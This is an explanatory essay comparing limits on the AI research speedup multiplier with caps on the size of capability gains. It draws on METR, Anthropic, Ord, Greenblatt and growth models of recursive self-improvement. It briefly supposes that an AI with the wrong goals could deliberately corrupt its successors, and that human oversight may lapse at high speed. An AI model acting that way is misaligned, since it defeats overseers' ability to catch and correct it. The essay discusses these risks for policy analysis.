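# Limiting how much AI speeds up AI research, instead of how large each capability gain may be

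## How AI speeds up AI research, and what a limit on that would mean

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) speed up their research by using their own systems to help build the next ones. The research speedup multiplier is how many times faster AI progress moves with AI assistance than without it. At 2x, two years of normal progress take one year. A speed cap limits this multiplier, while a size cap limits how large a capability gain from AI assistance may be in any one model or project.

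In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave researchers from METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, eleven weeks with its internal data and staff. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

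### The steps of AI research

AI research and development (R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. There is no settled list of its tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with the two main research jobs in a laboratory. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and put together the data.

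A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone first has to choose this idea over others that need the same computing time. An engineer then writes the code and runs the experiment on a small model. The researchers compare test scores with and without the change and work out whether any gain is real or due to chance. If the gain holds up, the laboratory uses the change in training its next large model, which can take months, and then trains that model further on particular skills.

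AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. They also judge that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. Laboratories also use models on a massive scale to grade the output of other models, a job that once needed human judgement. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a leading company who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

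People still matter most in choosing ideas. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which its AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

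*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own measurement of how much of its R&D work AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper, which was co-written by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also reports that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, cannot solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

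### The feedback loop

As AI improves, it does more of the research that produces better AI. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would cause an "intelligence explosion".

Chan and colleagues break the loop into two steps. First, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, because a lab can run many copies of any model that can do a researcher's task, and each copy may work faster than a person. Then the larger workforce builds a better model, which enlarges the workforce again.

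The paper roughly estimates how large that workforce could become. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could produce the output of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow that the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes AI systems that match experts at research and cost no more to run than today's, which do not yet match experts across the whole job.

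AI can speed up AI research while people still direct the work. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* distinguishes weak recursion from strong. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron was in ironmaking. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor on its own. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote the essay in his own name, sees ample evidence of the weak form inside AI companies and almost none of the strong. METR's findings are similar. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers at Anthropic remain in control and much of the acceleration comes from their use of models as research assistants, though METR expects fully autonomous contributions to play a larger role soon. The multiplier includes any speedup from AI assistance, whoever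 directs the work, so a speed cap would apply to weak recursion long before strong recursion arrived.

Several things slow this feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each further advance takes more labour. Experiments need computing time, and data can run short. Some tasks are hard to automate, and they limit the speed of the whole process. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as its AI produces it. A large training run can take three months or more, however many human or AI researchers there are. Whether progress speeds up or fades after full automation depends largely on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists express this relationship in an equation and summarise it in a single number, the returns to research effort.

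The safety worry is mainly about time. Rodriguez points out that if the time between models keeps shrinking, people have less time to check that each one is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

### Software progress and compute

A model can be better than its predecessor because its developer used more computing power or used it more effectively. Compute is the computing power that laboratories use to train AI systems, run them and test new ideas. Software progress is improvement from better algorithms, data and code, with compute held fixed.

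AI can speed up AI research by improving either software or hardware, but the feedback loop is much faster through software. If researchers, with AI help, find a way to run a model with half the compute, the laboratory can almost immediately run twice as many copies of it as research assistants on the chips it already owns. AI already helps design chips too, but that loop takes years because factories have to make the new chips and builders have to put up data centres. Software has recently been improving quickly. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level roughly every 4.5 months.

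A laboratory's models may improve faster because it has bought more chips, so anyone judging a speedup has to separate that effect from the effect of AI assistance. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, divides the inputs to AI progress into computing power, data and research work, and notes that AI assistance speeds up only the research work. AI therefore has to speed up research work by far more than two times to double overall progress.

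METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Ball replies that laboratories also need compute to run the AI assistants that write code and analyse experiments, and that they have expanded this use enormously since early 2024. He is right that the speedup requires compute. But this does not change the multiplier, because the assistants' work is AI assistance however many chips it takes. His point does affect the forecast, because a speedup that depends on ever more chips cannot grow faster than the chip supply.

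### Size caps and speed caps

A size cap might allow AI assistance to add at most 5 points to any new model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks (standardised tests of what a model can do). To apply the cap, an inspector would estimate what the model would have scored if people had built it without AI help and compare that with its actual score.

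A speed cap might limit a laboratory that uses AI to twice the rate of progress it would have without it. A year of work with AI could then bring at most two years' worth of progress.

Both rules let laboratories use AI in research up to a point, so neither is the ban on AI-assisted research that Ball argues against. Both also require comparing a laboratory's research with how it would have gone without AI. No laboratory runs a second copy of itself without AI, so most of the work in applying either rule is estimating that comparison.

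Existing proposals are similar to these rules but don't match them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would count every gain, including those made without AI help. Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, which is the same number as a 2x speed cap. Reaching the threshold does not require the company to stop or slow down. Rodriguez explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

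### Who needs the number, and how far experts disagree

Some of AI laboratories' own safety commitments depend on how much AI speeds up their research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold for such a speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company looked to have crossed it already, in a remark reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition. In a statement carried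 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Governments have less information than METR had. Sarma and colleagues found that the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research AI does or how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reporting compulsory. Even with that information, governments might not act. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary global slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Anthropic has said that it would expect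 to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Some commentators who fear the worst outcomes would go further. The blog thezvi says that the laboratories could choose to stop or that others could stop them, and Linch calls the present course incredibly dangerous and does not trust the companies to handle it.

Experts disagree about whether using AI for AI research will speed up progress by much. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation had not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*,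 thinks self-improvement is real but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, says it is "nonsense" that AI will start generating better and better AI by itself, because a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

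New data may not settle this soon. At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away evidence against its view. For example, models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software tools around the models and predict that the models would catch up quickly once the tools improved. When models did automate a new task, those who expected an explosion thought it would help automate the next one, and the others replied that the tasks automated first were unusually easy to describe and check.

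## Should a limit target speed or the size of gains?

Anyone drafting a limit on AI-assisted research needs to distinguish three quantities. The size of a gain is how much better a new model is than its predecessor. The time between gains is how long the laboratory took to get from one model to the next. Acceleration is how fast the laboratory is progressing compared with a baseline. For the research speedup multiplier, the baseline is the laboratory's own progress without AI.

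Suppose a laboratory takes six months to build a model that does the same work as its last one with half the compute, which is a twofold gain. If people alone would have needed a year, the multiplier on research speed is 2x. If they would have needed six months, the multiplier is 1x, and AI assistance has made no difference to the pace.

### How a laboratory could keep to one cap and break the other

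Under a size cap of 20%, AI assistance may make a new model at most 20% more efficient than people alone would have made it. A laboratory that releases a new model every month, with AI assistance adding 20% each time, complies with the cap, but over a year its gains compound to 1.2^12, or about 8.9x. A second laboratory that releases one model that year, with AI assistance adding 50%, breaks the cap, although it gained far less from AI than the first.

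Laboratories may split gains into small steps without trying to evade the cap, since they already routinely improve the same model several times by training it further after the main run. A drafter could prevent this by measuring every model against one fixed starting point, but that changes what the rule limits. If the running total of gains never resets, even a slow laboratory eventually reaches the cap, so the rule limits how capable AI-assisted models may get. If the total resets each year, the rule limits gains per year, which is a limit on speed.

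A speed cap has the opposite problem, because it allows large jumps between releases. Suppose people alone would double a model's efficiency every year, so that a 2x cap allows a laboratory using AI two doublings a year. If the laboratory releases nothing for two years, the cap allows its next model to be four doublings ahead of its last, or 16 times as efficient. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that larger jumps between releases are dangerous in themselves, because they take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrive.

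Size caps also depend on the scale used to measure the gain. If a model gets 98% of a set of tasks right and its successor gets 99%, the gain is one point on the accuracy scale. But the successor makes half as many mistakes, so it is twice as good on a scale of average time between failures. A 20% cap would allow the gain on the first scale but not on the second. Ord gives a similar example from chess, where progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A multiplier can avoid part of this problem, because it can compare how long a laboratory took to reach a given score with how long people alone would have needed. This comparison gives the same answer on any scale that ranks the models in the same order, but it requires an estimate of the time people would have needed.

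### Why progress could keep speeding up

The usual growth model of AI research shows how equal gains can arrive faster and faster. Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of a laboratory's software, and dA/dt is how fast that quality rises. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress. A value below 1 means a smaller speedup, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β.

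Now suppose AI does all the research and the laboratory's compute stays fixed. Better software lets the laboratory run proportionally more AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The equation then gives a percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If they are equal, progress continues at a steady rate. If λ is smaller, progress slows.

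Chan and colleagues take their values for λ and β from Ho and Whitfill's work on three areas of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate reaches ten times today's after about 8.5 doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months at the current pace, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and the ninth takes half a month. All nine take about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

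Each of the nine steps is the same size, so a size cap that let every model be twice as good as the last would allow all of them, even as the pace of progress rose more than tenfold. The pace would break a speed cap along the way, but a slow inspector could easily find out too late. On the same figures, the pace doubles after about nine and a half months and reaches tenfold less than eight months later. If an inspector needed six months to confirm the doubling, the pace would by then be more than five times where it started. These figures compare the pace with today's, which AI assistance has already raised, so they are not multipliers in the strict sense.

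The estimate rests on several strong assumptions. AI has to do all of the research, without being limited by compute or data. The value of r has to stay constant, though computational and physical limits must eventually push it below 1. Software gains also have to enlarge the research workforce in proportion. That is reasonable when a gain lets the laboratory run more copies, but Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable when the gain makes each copy more capable.

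The value of r is very uncertain even if all of this holds. The 90% ranges for the three areas of research are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Estimates from past data may be too high, because laboratories were rapidly adding compute in the same years and some software gains only work at large scale. They may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in an area, which is a rough measure that could bias the estimate in either direction.

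The average λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord, like the economists who developed the model, takes λ to be at most 1. If λ is set to 1 and r stays at 1.39, the time to a tenfold speedup rises from 17 months to about 23. A drafter therefore cannot work out that time from an estimate of r alone.

Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That contradicts a central estimate of r above 1, and the ranges are too wide to determine which is right.

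Better estimates of the exponents would still not give a reliable date for an explosion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the model in which new ideas arrive at random. Even with every parameter known, uncertainty about the time remaining shrank only in proportion to that time as the explosion approached. When an exponent near its critical value was uncertain, the average wait was infinite, even though an explosion was certain to come. A limit that takes effect when forecasters expect an explosion would therefore be hard to apply. A speed cap takes effect when the laboratory reaches a certain pace, whether or not an explosion follows.

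### The time between rounds of research

The growth model treats progress as continuous, but a laboratory has to build an improved system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for each round of this process the generation time, and argues that it largely determines how explosive progress can become.

Ord analyses curves that pass every finite level before a fixed date. The growth model produces such a curve whenever r is above 1, and with the figures from Chan and colleagues, the date is about 19 months after the start. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability, and treats this prediction as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality before then. He shows that capability can only become infinite by a fixed date if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. With a fixed generation time, there are only so many rounds before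 any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gain per round. If the rounds shorten fast enough, the same modest gain in each round is sufficient.

Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, and those computers double in speed in two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

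Ord thinks it highly unlikely that laboratories could cut generation times to almost nothing. Redesigning the software tools around a model takes seconds, but that is a small part of what makes AI better at research. Improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines can take decades. If the generation time settles at some minimum and each generation still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth would become steadily exponential. It would be much faster than today's and level off only as systems approached some limit on their capability.

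Faster AI research could make each capability gain larger. In the estimate from Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of software quality takes less time than a large training run, which can last three months or more. To keep up that pace, a laboratory would have to make bigger gains in each run or improve its models without a new run. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double roughly every two weeks, so a laboratory that released a model every three months would have to make each one about a hundred times better than the last. A size cap would be most useful in this case, because the gap in capability between models would be too large for anyone to learn much from one before the next arrived.

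A rule could also set a minimum time between gains. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model, one of its most capable, to improve future models. The company may lengthen the wait later. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he recommended 60 to 90 days. In Ord's terms, such a wait sets a minimum generation time, so the growth curve of capability could not become vertical. It does not limit how much each round may add, and a 14-day wait still allows up to 26 rounds a year.

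Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to test a waiting period before researchers can use a new AI model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This result comes from a single forecasting model, but the same reason would apply to most waiting periods. A cap on research speed would also count the speedup from the older AI model.

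### Why speed may be the greater danger

Safety checks do not automatically get twice as fast when AI research does. At a multiplier of 2x, models that would have come six months apart come three months apart. If a safety team needed four months to study a model, the laboratory would already have used it to help build the next. Ord also warns that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. If people took six months to notice, two generations of models would have followed at three-month intervals, or about twelve at two-week intervals.

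Some dangers speed up more easily than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computer security, because AI can find and fix software flaws as quickly as it exploits them, although defenders still have to wait for their organisations to act. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, have a similar worry about engineered viruses. They think jumps as large as the one Anthropic's Claude Mythos model made in computer security could come every week or even every day. Defenders would have almost no time to prepare for each one.

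Faster progress also widens the gap between those who have the newest AI and everyone else. Fist and Khan observe that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months, the public is three months of progress behind. If progress were ten times faster, the same delay would leave the public behind by what would take two and a half years at the usual pace. The gap would also widen for rival companies and countries a few months behind the leader, and Ord thinks this makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

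Laboratories can use extra time productively. Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay helped the company move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The count is Anthropic's own and does not show how serious the problems were.

Faster research can be dangerous without an explosion. Ord considers a case in which AI assistance makes research ten times faster and then never accelerates it further. Each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade, with many of the same dangers. The forum post *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* adds that software progress might become perhaps ten times faster once AI can do all AI research, and that this could happen just as extremely dangerous capabilities appear.

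### The case against making speed the main target

A system that can help someone make a deadly virus is dangerous however long it took to build. On this view, limits should depend on what a system can do, and developers should have to stop at certain levels of capability until safeguards are ready. Slower progress gives people more time to prepare for those levels, but if there is no good defence to prepare, it only postpones the harm. Fist and Khan think this may be true of some engineered viruses, because defenders might not be able to develop or deploy protection in time. A speed cap would therefore not replace rules about particular dangerous abilities.

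Ordinary progress may already be too fast. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to a creature so slow that it takes a whole day to say hello. A speed cap does nothing about this, because it only limits how much AI assistance adds to the baseline. At the rate Chan and colleagues assume for their first doubling, software efficiency rises about sixfold in a year. If that is the baseline, a 2x cap would allow a rise of about 40 times in a year. The economist Noah Smith, in his introduction to Naam's essay, doubts that the debate about an explosion matters much in practice, since AI is improving so quickly anyway.

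Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He thinks this would probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If he is right, a 2x cap is far too weak, and even a 1x cap might be too weak. People who think a year or two would be enough have more reason to support a speed cap, since keeping AI from compressing that time could make a real difference.

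Dangerous abilities can also appear between one model and the next. A laboratory progressing at its normal rate could release a model that was only slightly better overall but could now break into well-protected computer systems. Neither a speed cap nor a size cap on an overall score would prevent this. Someone has to test each model for the particular ability, preferably before the laboratory uses it internally. A size cap helps somewhat, because testers know better what to look for when a model is close to one they already know.

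Dean Ball of Hyperdimensional thinks the real danger is AI controlling the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. He supports laws against that, but worries that a wider fear of AI-assisted research will hold back progress in biomedicine, economic growth and national security. His distinction is useful, since a laboratory could double its pace while people made every important decision, or hand those decisions to AI and gain little speed. But oversight is hard to maintain at high speed, because people can only oversee as much work as they have time to read, and a laboratory under pressure to go faster has a reason to stop reading. A speed cap would ease that pressure, though drafters would still need a separate rule on who makes the decisions.

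Slower research would also delay benefits such as new medicines, and AI could speed up safety work. Chan and colleagues accept both points, and add that even very capable AI might not transform other technologies quickly because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The benefit to safety depends on how much of the extra research laboratories devote to it, and Fist and Khan expect competition to push laboratories towards capabilities. Fist and Khan argue that a temporary limit on automated AI research would not necessarily slow innovation as a whole, because companies could move people and compute to using existing AI in other fields or to making further automation safer. Companies might still need an incentive to do either.

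Others expect progress to stay fairly steady without any limit. Lambert thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, for three reasons. First, the research AI can automate is too narrow, because AI agents are good at improving a single score while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In his view, more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. Second, each added agent helps less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, some people can still make good use of 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Third, people will still decide who gets money and compute, although he considers this a smaller obstacle.

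Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) argues that a shortage of suitable data could also slow AI progress. AI can produce its own training data for coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but this may not work as well in other fields. Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, although he found the possibility credible.

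If these sceptics are right that AI assistance never speeds up progress by much, a speed cap would require little of laboratories beyond measuring and reporting. Fist and Khan think concrete thresholds could therefore help the two sides agree, since people who expect no great acceleration lose little by accepting a limit they never expect to reach. A low cap would be harder to agree on, because Lambert himself expects a year or more of rapid progress as laboratories take up the new tools, and that one-off gain could exceed a 2x cap without leading to anything explosive.

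### Using more than one limit

A drafter could combine the speed and size caps, or limit total growth in capability over a fixed period, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Ord lists a monthly version of this limit among the possible restrictions. The table applies a 20% size cap, a 2x speed cap and a limit of fivefold growth a year to four invented cases. In the first three, people alone would double a model's efficiency every year.

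| What happens | 20% size cap | 2x speed cap | Fivefold growth limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance adds 20% every month | Kept | Broken: 4.2x | Broken: 18-fold in a year |
| AI assistance adds 50% once in a year | Broken | Kept: 1.6x | Kept: threefold in a year |
| One release after two years at twice the no-AI pace | Broken: four times better than people alone would have made it | Kept: exactly 2x | Kept: fourfold a year on average |
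| People improve efficiency tenfold in a year without AI | Kept | Kept: 1x | Broken |

With both caps in force, a laboratory could neither split its gains into many small releases nor save them up for one large release. But the size cap would also forbid the second case, in which the laboratory makes modest use of AI and releases one model. A more generous size cap would avoid that. It could allow the gains a laboratory normally makes between models and forbid only jumps so large that tests of the previous model would be a poor guide to the new one. The speed cap would then be the main limit on the pace, which it controls better than the size cap does.

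The growth limit is the only one of the three that would restrict progress when the baseline is already fast. It is also the easiest to check where a good measure of capability exists, because inspectors don't have to estimate what people would have achieved without AI. But it would restrict gains from human ideas, and from extra compute if the measure covered total capability. How strict it is also depends heavily on the scale, since fivefold growth in one measure may be a small change in another. The period matters too. In the third case, a yearly average hides a 16-fold jump, and a limit on growth in any single month would catch it only if inspectors measured models when the laboratory finished them, not when it released them.

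Every extra rule gives a regulator more power over which companies may go ahead. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed limits to slow every company except a favoured one. A multiplier offers some protection if inspectors calculate it the same way for each company, but it can also favour a laboratory with a fast baseline, since two laboratories held to 2x may still progress at very different speeds.

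## Defining the speedup precisely

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that AI was far from doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa (2026) reports in a note for METR that a month earlier the company's staff had estimated that AI raised their output about fourfold. Both can be true, because a person's output and the pace of a company's progress are different quantities. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for leaving unclear what a fourfold gain meant. In Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he sets out several meanings, and anyone setting a speed cap has to choose among them.

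### Five meanings of "3x faster"

Someone who claims that AI makes research three times faster could mean any of five things.

A task speedup applies to one kind of work. If a script that used to take an engineer three hours now takes one, the task speedup is 3x. This is the easiest of the five speedups to measure and the least informative about the pace of research, because the engineer still has to choose experiments, wait for them and interpret the results.

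A labour speedup covers everything that researchers do. Greenblatt imagines a company that gives up all AI assistance, or keeps only the AI of 2020, and in return has every employee work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The labour speedup is the X at which the company would be indifferent between making this trade and keeping its current AI. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration.

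The company could instead trade AI for X times as many employees, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company as its present staff. Greenblatt calls this parallel labour acceleration, and X is usually much larger for the same AI.

The claim could also be about software progress, which speeds up less than labour does because faster researchers still share the same computers for their experiments.

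Overall AI progress also depends on growth in training compute, which AI assistance barely affects. Greenblatt credits about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. By his rough estimates, a 4x labour speedup from faster work makes software progress about 2.15x as fast and overall progress 1.75x as fast.

The table applies the same figures to a claim of 3x. The first row assumes that coding takes half of researchers' time.

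| What is 3x | Resulting speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|
| Coding tasks | About 1.2x |
| Labour, as three times the staff | About 1.2x |
| Labour, as staff working three times faster | About 1.6x |
| Software progress | About 2.3x |
| Overall AI progress | 3x |

A laboratory could truthfully claim a 3x speedup in every row, but a 2x cap on overall progress would forbid only the last two. The conversions are uncertain, but no plausible figures would make the five meanings equivalent.

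The share of work that AI does is different from the speedup. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, the company does not get ten times as much research done, because people still spend time explaining what they want and checking the results.

### Faster workers and more workers

Suppose a researcher has to run ten experiments, and the result of each one determines the next. Each takes a day of thinking and coding. If she works three times faster, her ten days of work shrink to a little over three. Two extra colleagues don't help much, because nobody can design the tenth experiment before seeing the result of the ninth. They can start other projects, but usually ones the laboratory thought less promising.

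Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated the effects of faster researchers and of more researchers at the same imaginary company. Making all its researchers 30 times faster would speed up software progress by about 7x rather than 30x, since each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. Also having 30 times as many researchers would multiply the pace by only about another 3x, with a range of 1.5x to 6x. These figures are guesses, based partly on informal polls. In a later model by the same group, multiplying the number of coders by some factor is worth roughly as much as multiplying their speed by the square root of that factor. For example, nine times the staff is worth about as much as working 3x faster.

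The gap is smaller for work that is easy to divide among people, such as reading thousands of a model's answers. Employees may find it natural to answer in terms of extra staff, because a researcher who runs many AI agents at once is in some ways more like a manager with extra staff than a person who types faster. A survey or a rule has to specify which of the two it means.

### Work that people would not have done without AI

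Greenblatt defines "current work acceleration" as how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This measure seems simpler, but it can be badly misleading because people use AI for tasks they would never have done by hand.

Suppose a researcher spends 38 hours of her week on work that AI doesn't help with, and in the other two hours AI builds her a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours to write by hand. Doing all that work without AI would have taken 78 hours, so the speedup appears to be 1.95x. But without AI, she would not have written the dashboard. If it is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code, the range Kwa considers for such projects, it counts as two to eight hours of useful work. Her labour speedup is then between 1x and 1.15x. Kwa gives real examples from METR, including a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Epoch AI treats estimates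 of how long AI-assisted code would take by hand as only an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

A definition can also overstate the speedup, because some work that only AI can do is very valuable. Greenblatt's earlier essay, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, defined the labour speedup relative to the AI publicly available in January 2023. A commenter pointed out that laboratories train reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, partly with data and grades from other AI models. Without those, the method might not work at all, and employees working twice as fast might not make up for the loss. Under the essay's definition, a fairly weak model used this way might already have provided more than a 2x speedup, which is clearly not what Greenblatt meant.

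Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees might do or would typically do, and accepted that this made the definition less precise. The reader then raised the opposite problem. An AI that was mediocre at ordinary research tasks but excellent at mass-producing training environments could set off an intelligence explosion while scoring below 2x. Greenblatt suggested a test that could be met by either a 2x speedup of the work people would typically do or overall AI progress more than 1.5x faster. The second condition is useful in a rule because it covers acceleration from sources that nobody thought to list.

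### The multiplier in *AI 2027*

*Takeoff Forecast*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, and contains one of the most detailed definitions of a research speedup. It compares a leading AI project that uses AI to improve its algorithms with the same project limited to AI from 2024 or earlier. Neither may increase its compute significantly. If the limited project needs N weeks to match one week of the other's progress, the "AI R&D progress multiplier" is N. The multiplier covers only software progress.

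Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the multiplier a value at each of four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the company's best coder on AI research, 30x faster and with 30 copies per human researcher | 5x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human AI researcher in every part of the job, at the same speed and scale | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250x |
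| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceed the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000x |

The values are judgements based on very little data. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster, then estimated how much a laboratory would gain by using the extra code to waste less compute and move faster between experiments. The product of their estimates was 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x. For the superhuman AI researcher they tried three methods, which gave 417x, 26x and 24x. The first result felt too high to them, and they settled on 25x. The two largest values rest on a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times faster if all its researchers had the best judgement about experiments than if they all had average judgement. Kokotajlo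 and Lifland squared this to get a further tenfold gain, and then guessed another eightfold gain for superintelligence.

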